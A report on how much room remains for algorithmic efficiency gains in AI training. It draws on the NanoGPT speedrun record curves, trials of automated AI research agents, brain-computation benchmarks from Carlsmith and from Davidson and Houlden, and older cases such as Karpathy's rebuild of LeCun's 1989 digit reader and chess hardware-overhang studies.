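Running costs do come down later. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching that score took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The price per token was higher in December, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. That rate is close to the price declines Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured.

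Some abilities have no compute equivalent. By 2023, scaffolds had let GPT-4 collect items in Minecraft and carry out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. A bare language model can't do these things, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for them. Epoch AI makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which let models complete long software tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at answering time.

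### Why there is no reliable yearly rate

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use after pretraining or how much it improves scores. Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that there is not enough public data to estimate a growth trend. The main figure he knows of, threefold a year, comes from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

Counting the computation is difficult even in principle. Heim and Koessler point out that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that other companies often do it too, so no single total exists. The balance between pretraining and post-training has also shifted. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Fitting a trend line to published totals would count all of the resulting improvement as a gain in efficiency.

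### Abilities already present in trained models

Step-by-step prompting required no further training, so the models it improved already had the ability it brought out. The GPT-3 paper showed that a large model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. It appeared in May 2020, according to the references in Davidson and colleagues. Researchers described a version of step-by-step prompting with written intermediate results in December 2021, and step-by-step prompting itself in January 2022, so it took about 20 months for anybody to publish the idea of adding the reasoning to the examples. Users may have noticed the effect earlier, which publication dates would not show.

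Turning the prompt into a training method took longer. A 2022 paper fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning, but OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024, 32 months after the paper on step-by-step prompting. Some of the delay was probably because models were still too small, not because researchers overlooked the idea. Step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and Ho thinks reasoning training only became valuable at about the scale of GPT-4.

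In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reliably raised the share of puzzles their models solved on the first attempt. When allowed 16 attempts, the larger models did about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. Much of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving puzzles that the models could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously rated below 5%. It also made some wrong moves more likely.

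For this reason, Davidson and colleagues advise developers to treat the result of any test of dangerous abilities as a lower bound and to act before a model reaches the level that worries them. Token limits also affect results. In 2026, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task in its cybersecurity tests. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

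Nobody knows how much ability remains hidden in today's models. Davidson and colleagues thought that some methods, such as majority voting, were probably one-time gains, and that others, such as tool use and fine-tuning data, had room to improve. The later results fit both expectations. Elaborate scaffolds have stopped helping the strongest models, and reinforcement learning has produced a new gain.

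The first reasoning models added about one order of magnitude on mathematics and science tests, with a range from zero to two. There is fairly good evidence that the gain was large, but its size is uncertain. It can't be added directly to the 3.5 orders of magnitude from pretraining, because researchers measured the pretraining gain in loss rather than test scores.

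## Estimating what is left from the record of discoveries

The record of past discoveries is evidence about what researchers have yet to find. One way to use it is to treat algorithmic improvements as a stock that researchers gradually use up. The stock may be running low if new improvements keep getting smaller, or if researchers working independently keep finding the same ones. But if a few large discoveries account for most of the total gain, a run of small ones is weak evidence about the next large one.

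### A contest with a complete record

To apply these ideas, we need a field in which people have logged every discovery. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan founded, is unusually well documented. Contestants train a network of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a fixed body of web text with eight H100 chips. The goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text in the least time, and each new record comes with its code.

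METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. The record was 95.2 seconds in February 2026. The newest, from June, is 77.5 seconds, about 35 times faster than the start. According to AI Engineer (2026), which runs a conference for developers, an automated research system built by the company Recursive set the June record.

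A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing work. METR traced each idea to its source and found that techniques contestants took straight from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, techniques they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and techniques they invented gave 1.6-fold. These multiply to the total, apart from rounding. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention.

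Gundlach calculates that the gain averages a factor of 1.6 a year over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2, and a separate analysis by Whitfill gives nearly the same rate. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach estimates that running the same operations faster on the chips has contributed a factor of only about 1.1 since 2024. The contest's starting code was already highly optimized, so there was little left to gain that way.

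### Extending the curve of records

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked for a formula that predicts the size of the next record. They began with video games, which people compete to finish in the least time, and collected 1,731 records from 25 contests. Improvements shrank according to a power law:

g = A · t^β

Here g is the size of the improvement that follows record number t, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new one. A is the size of the first improvement, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the improvements shrink. The tenth improvement is a tenth as large as the first if β is −1, and about a third as large if β is −0.5. Individual improvements scatter widely around this trend.

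Adding up the steps from the first record to record number T gives a total gain of roughly

G = A · (T^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1),

again as a logarithm. If β is below −1, the term T^(β+1) fades to zero and the total levels off at A/(−β − 1), however long people keep trying. The record then has a floor above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

For the video games, β averaged −0.93, too close to −1 to tell whether a typical contest has a floor. For machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to 2021, it was about −0.5, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that they were far from saturated. They also suspected that most benchmarks have some error that nobody can remove, in which case the steps must eventually shrink faster.

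No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, which was too few to determine the shape of the curve. An alternative formula, in which the steps shrink exponentially, predicted the next result almost as well, with a typical error of 17.3% compared with 16.9%. Exponentially shrinking steps add up to a finite total, so the records are compatible with either unlimited headroom or a hard floor.

Applying the power law to the NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough estimate of what is left. By record 20, in January 2025, the time had fallen from 45 minutes to about 3, a 15-fold speedup. By record 77 the speedup was 31-fold. A curve with β = −1.22 passes through both points and levels off at a total speedup of about 260-fold, which leaves another eightfold gain and a floor near 10 seconds. Replacing the second point with the 79.7 seconds reached at record 83 changes β to −1.20, which raises the total speedup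 to nearly 400-fold and the remaining gain to almost twelvefold. Six more records raised the estimate of what was left by about 40%. This is a very crude fit, and the steps vary so much that the true β could be −1, in which case there is no floor.

Fitting the curve also doesn't predict when the next record will come. The speedrun stalled near three minutes from January to July 2025. The world record (WR) then fell quickly, as described in the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. One reader of the post had thought the contest was saturated.

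An older model of records treats each attempt as a random draw from a fixed pool. Beating a result in the top 10% takes about ten draws. The new record will be around the top 5%, so beating it takes about 20. Under this model, the wait between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time. Erdil and Sevilla found instead that the waits in games and machine learning were roughly constant or grew slowly. One possible explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that people search through combinations of ideas, and each new idea doubles the number of combinations. Erdil and Sevilla object that a model in which the rate of search can vary freely will fit almost any pattern of records, so it explains little.

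### When a few finds carry the total

In Erdil and Sevilla's model, an improvement ten times larger than the recent ones turns up about once in 50 records. These rare finds matter more when improvements vary more in size. In a field with 50 improvements of 2% each and one tenfold improvement, the small ones multiply to 2.7 (1.02^50), so the tenfold one supplies most of the total. Someone who looked only at the latest 30 improvements, all of them 2%, would expect the next to be 2% as well, even if it turned out to be the tenfold one.

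At large scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule supplied most of the gain. In the speedrun, by contrast, METR sorted the records by how non-obvious the ideas were and found that the shallow and moderate ones together gave about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold in total. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 (31/21) for everything deeper. Contestants got a 30% speedup in record 12 by switching to a newly released library function for the attention step.

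The burst of progress in 2025 also came from many modest changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 of them, with rough estimates of the time each saved, from 0.5 to 4 seconds. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, and the four largest account for half of that. On the contest's medium track, which uses a network of about 350 million parameters, Gundlach found that the vast majority of records were modest improvements on the one before.

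How much an idea sped up training in the contest was a poor guide to its importance elsewhere. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimizer. The update to a matrix of parameters is often much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to even out the directions before applying the update, so the network also learns from the weaker ones. Muon cannot have contributed more than the factor of 1.5 that METR's count leaves for all the deeper ideas, yet the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later used it. Smaller ideas have also been used elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the recent improvements to nanochat, his cheap replication of GPT-2, came from the speedrun's code.

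### Overlap between searchers

Suppose two people search for improvements without talking to each other. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 improvements appear on both lists. The second person has found half of what the first one found. If the second person also found half of all the improvements that exist, the total is 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together they have found 25, so five are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next.

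The estimate is too low when some ideas are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy ideas, which each of two searchers has a 70% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, which each has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each searcher finds 18 ideas, 14 easy and 4 hard. They have about 10 in common, nearly all of them easy (20 × 0.7² = 9.8, plus 80 × 0.05² = 0.2). The formula gives 18 × 18 / 10, or about 32, when the true number is 100. Searchers who have read the same papers also miss many of the same ideas, which lowers the estimate further. If they deliberately search different areas, the estimate rises.

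The AI company Prime Intellect came close to running this experiment in August 2026. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents built on 18 models, all without internet access. The agents worked on the speedrun's optimizer track, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of them similar to published ones.

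People had already found a way to save at least another 126 steps, although so much overlap would normally suggest that little was left to find. The models had presumably learned from much the same literature, so their searches were far from independent.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports that a team of agents found an improvement that a single agent had missed. The task was a nanochat benchmark in which each experiment is a five-minute training run on one chip. The single agent and the team started with the same well-tuned program, language model and list of known dead ends. The single agent ran 100 experiments without an accepted improvement, while the team accepted seven changes in 93. The team's first accepted change, to the order of a normalization step, was not among the single agent's 100 proposals. Together, the seven changes lowered the error by only about 0.5%,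 and one of them was just a new measurement of how noisy the starting program was.

### Agents against people

AI agents began to appear in the speedrun's official history in late 2025 and early 2026. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, lists improvements of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% from three of them, Locus, Hiverge and Aster. A fourth, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored one of the settings without warning. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, but added that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. It also noted that each of the four had a human co-author, so nobody knows how much the agents did alone.

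Only a year or so earlier, agents had difficulty reimplementing improvements that contestants had already made, even with the detailed hints in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*.

Agents have since got much better at searching for improvements, but not at inventing new methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May when agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs. The better of the two cut the optimizer-track record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, partly by building on methods that people were publishing at the time. In one phase the rules required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

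In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% off the speedrun time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts this at about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that fail. Halving the time would take about 70 such steps (1.01^70 ≈ 2), or 1,100 hours, if each step kept taking 16 hours, which is doubtful.

METR then ran AI agents on the same code to find their expenditure horizon, the budget above which people make progress more cheaply. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000, so the agents were competitive for about the first 1% at best.

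It is unclear how much better organization would help. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, built a system that keeps a running tree of hypotheses and results. On six research tasks, including model training, its average gain was more than 2.5 times that of two standard coding agents with the same budget. But Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prime Agent* that the choice of agent software made little difference to the final speedrun record compared with the noise.

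The choice of model mattered much more in Prime Intellect's August test. Weaker models dropped an idea after one noisy run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization method because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

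### Why the steps are small

The first 20 speedrun records gave a factor of 15 and the next 57 only a factor of about two. The smaller gains may mean that few improvements are left, but the early gains came mostly from importing published methods. When those ran short, contestants began inventing their own, and a third of the later records rest on new ideas. New ideas are still producing gains. The human record on the optimizer track fell 13%, from 2,990 steps in May 2026 to 2,600 in August.

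The contest's rules are a better explanation. They fix the text, the target loss and, within narrow limits, the size of the network, so they exclude better data, post-training and larger budgets. Gundlach found no speedrun idea whose benefit clearly grows with scale, and the gains were about the same at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. Jordan has noted that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. The contest may also overstate ordinary progress at its own scale. Its record implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply 2.85-fold. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their code to the benchmark, but also thinks the experiments probably missed some real innovations.

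Weak searching is a better explanation for the agents' results than for the contest's. An agent that gives up on good ideas, or never proposes anything new, will find nothing whether or not improvements remain. Its failures are therefore poor evidence about headroom, although its successes show that people had missed something.

Gundlach thinks that training efficiency at this scale could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, certainly if the rules allow larger changes to the network. Under the current rules, the curve of records implies that very roughly one order of magnitude remains, but adding six records changed that estimate by 40%. It is a weak estimate for the contest and of almost no use for predicting gains from large changes of method, which supplied most of the past gains at scale.

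## Setting an upper limit from the human brain and physics

One way to estimate headroom is to ask how efficient learning could ever become, rather than extrapolate from past discoveries. The usual benchmark is the human brain, which can learn to do research with its own computation and a few decades of experience. If an AI needs far more computation to become equally good, more efficient learning is at least possible.

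### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates that model the brain's mechanisms, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

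Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, the usual figure for a human lifetime of learning. Counting only sixteen waking hours a day lowers this to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a small change compared with Carlsmith's range for the brain, which is 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime.

These numbers are estimates of how much computation would be enough given the right software, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. If the true number is higher, the brain learns less efficiently than these estimates imply, and AI has less room to improve by matching it.

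### From a future AI to a human learner

Davidson and Houlden use this benchmark to estimate the distance to the effective limit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They measure from a future AI that can fully automate AI research, because they simulate what happens after it appears. They assume its developer trains it with 10²⁸ FLOP. A human expert needs 10²⁴ FLOP to learn, so the AI's training is 4 OOMs less efficient, and they widen this to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

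The comparison also assumes that each FLOP the AI uses while working is as useful as one in an expert's brain. This fits their definition of the AI, which replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. Replacing 1,000 researchers this way takes the equivalent of 900,000 brains (1,000 × 30 × 30), and a laboratory with 10²¹ FLOP per second could run a million at 10¹⁵ each.

Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain's computing speed is enough to produce the whole range of 2 to 6 OOMs, so the range doesn't include any uncertainty about the size of the training run. A brain that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second uses 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime, which leaves a gap of 2 OOMs, while one that runs at 10¹³ leaves a gap of 6. If the brain ran at 10²¹, the AI would already learn more efficiently than a person.

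Estimates from 2026 suggest that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP is a year or two away. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known run and finds that training computation grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run 20 times larger, at 10²⁸ FLOP, would follow about 1.9 years after Grok 4, around the middle of 2027. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. *My picture of the present in AI* supports the 2026 figure with a calculation that about 200,000 H100 chips, each doing 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months at 40% utilization.

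If developers could automate AI research with a training run of the 2026 size, the gap to the brain would be 3.1 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

### Seven ways to learn better than a brain

The brain is not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a learner could beat it.

The first three concern experience. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, but 30 years of life is only about 10⁹ seconds. By Chinchilla's rule, that is far too little data for a network of its size. People also spend little of their time on focused study of their own field, while an AI can study all day, three times as long as someone who studies for eight hours. Most teaching material is also far from the best that anyone could write.

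The other four concern the brain itself and how people work together. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby information, while a computer can adjust a whole network at once. People also differ widely in ability, which suggests that evolution has left room for improvement. By a rough calculation, doubling the brain's computation is equivalent to adding 30 IQ points, so another 100 points would correspond to about ten times the computation. Evolution searches blindly, so better learning rules probably exist. Finally, people must coordinate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal signals directly.

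| Factor | Low gain | High gain | Spread (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
| Irrelevant data | 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Data quality | 3 | 300 | 2.0 |
| Physical constraints on the brain | 3 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Variation between people | 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Better learning rules | 3 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Coordination | 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Product | 7,290 (3.9 OOMs) | 90 trillion (14.0 OOMs) | 10.1 |

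Davidson and Houlden round the product to a range of 4 to 14 OOMs. They lower the upper end to 10 because they think 14 is extremely high and some gains may be counted twice. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

That is the distance from the software of a future AI, not from the software of 2025. For a version of their simulation that starts earlier, they add 3 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 19. These estimates are for gains in capability with training computation held fixed. They think there is much less room to cut the computation needed for a fixed capability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for one forward pass.

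Most of the ranges are guesses. In the comments on the paper's forum post, one reader asked why better learning rules should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits barely constrain the number. Davidson replied that this item covers all other possible improvements and is especially ungrounded. The estimates came from interviewing people about possible gains and having others review the results. Davidson also agreed that the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

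### The factor that carries the spread

The range of estimates for the brain's shortage of data accounts for 4 of the 10 OOMs between the low and high totals. If the seven factors vary independently, it accounts for about two thirds of the variance, because its squared spread is 16 and the squared spreads of all seven add up to about 24.

This factor comes from applying Chinchilla's scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the brain, with synapses as parameters (N = 10¹⁴) and seconds as data points (D = 10⁹). With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (A = 406, α = 0.34, B = 411 and β = 0.28), the parameter term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.24, so nearly all of the brain's removable loss comes from having too little data. A much smaller network could reach the same loss with more data. The one that needs the least compute has about 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion data points, and takes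 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train (6ND). The same formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the brain, which is 4.7 OOMs more. Davidson and Houlden report 4.5 OOMs, using code that Tamay Besiroglu wrote for them.

The answer is hard to believe, because a network with 250 million parameters is a sixth of the size of the largest GPT-2, which is nowhere near a human expert. The brain must therefore get more out of each data point than Chinchilla's curve allows. But that would also make it less short of data, which shrinks the estimated saving. If the brain gets 1,000 times as much from each data point (so that D in the formula becomes 1,000 times larger), the same calculation gives a saving of only 2.3 OOMs. At a million times as much, the saving is 0.4 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance between parameters and data for a brain may be completely different from Chinchilla's.

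A pessimist might therefore drop this factor. The other six, at their low values, multiply to 3⁶ = 729, or 2.9 OOMs. Adding the low estimate of 2 OOMs for the gap between the AI and the brain gives 4.9. If better data and better learning rules are also worth nothing, the remaining four factors of three multiply to 81, or 1.9 OOMs, and the total falls to 3.9. This is slightly more than the 3.5 OOMs that pretraining probably gained at the largest budgets between 2012 and 2023. So even pessimistic assumptions leave a lot of room, unless the comparison with the brain is misleading.

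### Two related estimates

The March 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues gives 12 or 13 OOMs for software, depending on the copy. It starts from a guess that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This would make the model 5 OOMs less efficient than a human learner. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs from Davidson and Houlden's seven factors gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

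It is therefore not an independent estimate. The two midpoints, 11 and 12, differ only because the assumed training runs differ by a factor of ten. Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026 is about an eightieth of 10²⁹, and using it as the note's starting point would lower the midpoint to about 10.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt starts from the compute needed to run an AI rather than train it. He estimates that the brain uses perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one H100 chip could do as much thinking as about ten humans. The brain is probably far from optimal for work such as programming, because it uses much of its capacity for the senses, its signals are noisy, and it can't train on thousands of lifetimes of practice in parallel, as an AI can. Greenblatt guesses that AI could be 10² to 10⁷ times more efficient than the brain at coding and engineering, with a smaller gain for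 processing video. With his working figure of 10⁴, one chip could run the equivalent of 100,000 humans.

Greenblatt's range of 2 to 7 OOMs beyond the brain overlaps with Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 but is lower. The overlap is only slight support for either range, because they measure different things and Greenblatt reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper. Both ranges also depend on judgement about how badly evolution designed the brain for this kind of work.

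### Why Landauer's limit applies to chips

Physics gives a much firmer limit, but for hardware. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Davidson and colleagues convert this into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8, and they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips now reach about 10¹³, which leaves about 6.5 OOMs. They expect improvements to current chip technology to provide only about 2 of these. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

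Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for each operation, but it doesn't limit software, which determines how many operations a task needs. Training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 10¹¹ joules (28 megawatt-hours) on today's chips and about 33,000 joules (9 watt-hours) on chips at Landauer's limit. A better learning algorithm might need only 10²² FLOP, and no law of thermodynamics gives the smallest number that would work.

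Landauer's principle does help with the brain benchmark, by limiting how much the brain can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 6 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Carlsmith used this kind of argument to conclude that a computer is unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second to match the brain. This ceiling is six OOMs above his central estimate.

### People learn from much less data

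The gap between people and AI looks even wider in data than in computation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much data as that person.

The brain partly makes up for this by computing more for each token. Spreading 10²⁴ FLOP over 200 million tokens gives 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token. A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10¹³ per token, nearly 400 times less. An AI that learned exactly as a person does would therefore need 500,000 times less text but only 1,300 times less computation. Algorithmic headroom is about computation, so the estimate should use the factor of 1,300.

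Dwarkesh Patel argues that evolution could not have stored a trained network in the genome. The genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and the brain still has to learn within one lifetime. Patel is responding to the common objection that it is unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random numbers, because evolution did the earlier training.

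*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives more weight to what people already know before they start a task. Teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning about objects, motion and other people. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), in which hiding the main familiar visual cues in a simple video game raised players' finishing time from under 2 minutes to over 20. Steven Byrnes objected in the discussion that prior experience can't be the whole answer, because no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, playing games and reading, and then learn to drive with 30 hours of practice.

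Another reply is that children also learn from sight, hearing and touch. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that sensory experience would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still at least 100 times less than most frontier models get. But people who are deaf or blind have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people good learners. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point, and also considers whether children do better because they choose what to learn. Choosing the most useful examples could in theory speed up learning enough to explain the entire gap, but the things children choose to explore don't look especially informative.

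The brain's size explains a little of why people need less data than models do. A larger network needs less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. But Chinchilla's law has separate terms for parameters and data, and enlarging the network shrinks only the parameter term. In a model with the best balance, the data term is about 55% of the removable loss. Even an infinitely large network, which would eliminate the parameter term, could reach the same loss with a data term only 1.82 times as large. It would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Dwarkesh Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

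Developers can also use more computation to make a system learn from less data. The LessWrong essay describes EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of its environment and plans inside it. It scored above the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, although it did badly on some games that require long exploration. Such systems do much more computation for each real experience. The essay concludes that closing the data gap would mostly take more total computation than frontier training uses. Byrnes doubts that this extra computation explains human learning, since people mostly stop taking in new experience while rehearsing something in their heads.

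Developers don't have to close the gap with the brain. A company trains a model once and then runs it for many users, so even very inefficient training can be practical. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP spread over a billion sessions comes to 10¹⁹ FLOP per session, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use in under three hours. This weakens the commercial case for learning from less data, and makes it more likely that gains of this kind remain undiscovered. It also means that AI can overtake people at many tasks without these gains.

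### From a limit to gains that people can reach

The brain shows that some physical system can learn with the brain's amount of data and energy, but not that a program on today's chips could do it with 10²⁴ FLOP. The brain stores memories where it computes, while a computer has to move data between memory and processor. Carlsmith assumes in his FLOP counts that memory and communication are never the bottleneck, but they often are. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store, so the program had to regenerate them at every time step. A learning method that constantly updates 10¹⁴ connections might take little time and energy in a brain but a lot on a GPU, even if the number of operations is the same.

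Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and its learning rules together, while software researchers have to work with the chips they have. Davidson and Houlden mention this as a reason for caution. The LessWrong essay adds that learning rules modelled on biology have not matched standard training methods on large networks. Many of these rules solve problems that only living tissue has. Computers can do things brains can't, such as make exact copies and adjust a whole network at once, so the net advantage could lie with either.

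The larger difficulty is that researchers may be unable to reach the limit. Finding the best learning algorithm might require a sequence of ideas that nobody would think to try, or experiments too large for anyone to run. Davidson and Houlden note that the gains they list are much bigger than any that researchers have achieved so far. The largest example they cite from Epoch AI is a 2 OOM gain in training efficiency over three years for a model like GPT-2.

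The estimate of 2 to 6 OOMs of headroom up to the level of the brain is based on a learner that exists, although it runs on very different hardware. No known learner reaches the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain, and that estimate is based on seven guesses about how much better a learner could be. A forecaster who needs one number from this approach should give the first range much more weight.

By the brain benchmark, training the largest models of 2026 takes about 3 orders of magnitude more compute than human learning, with a range of about 1 to 5 from uncertainty about the brain alone. There is moderate evidence that this headroom exists, but the estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond it is close to guesswork.

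## Checking the estimate against fields that missed easy gains

The brain shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not whether researchers tend to overlook gains they could already have made. Some evidence on that comes from several other fields where people found an improvement years after its ingredients were available. For each improvement, we can ask how large it was and what delayed it. The likely obstacles are weak hardware, missing data, a mistaken belief and too little incentive to look.

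### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images and took three days to train on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022, using similar images from a later collection because the originals are probably lost. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, and his version misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper.

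Karpathy then kept the data and the size of the network and changed the methods. A newer loss function let the network memorize the training images perfectly, but it misread 87 test images. A newer optimizer brought this down to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel to add variety brought it to 43. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a simpler activation function lowered it to 32. Together, these changes removed about 60% of the errors. The final recipe went through the images 80 times instead of 23, so it would have taken almost 12 days in 1989.

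Trained on about seven times as many images, the network misread 54 test images with the 1989 methods and 24 with the new ones. The old methods processed 5 million examples in that larger run (50,000 images, 100 times each) and still did worse than the new methods did after 583,000. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least 8.6, and probably more, because Karpathy found that extra passes through the original images barely helped the old methods.

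Karpathy expected any large further gain to require a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer. Some well-known later inventions, such as normalizing signals inside the network, mostly matter in much larger models. A 1989 workstation could have run the improved recipe, but researchers published dropout only in 2012 and the original version of the optimizer in 2014, after years of larger experiments. Weak hardware delayed the discovery of these methods more than it would have limited their use.

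### Modern chess programs on old computers

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how much hardware that level of play needs with better software. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine, and matched each limit to the speed of an old processor. At the speed of a 1994 home computer, the program reached Kasparov's rating. Hippke estimated the gap between old and new software at two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or about ten years.

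Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measured speeds of Stockfish on old machines. This moved the date to 1997, and programs of the period did not play that well on ordinary PCs until about 2006. Better software also helps much less on very slow machines. Halving the computation lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points when it could examine 17 million positions per move, but by 335 points when it could examine about 8,500, near the bottom of the range.

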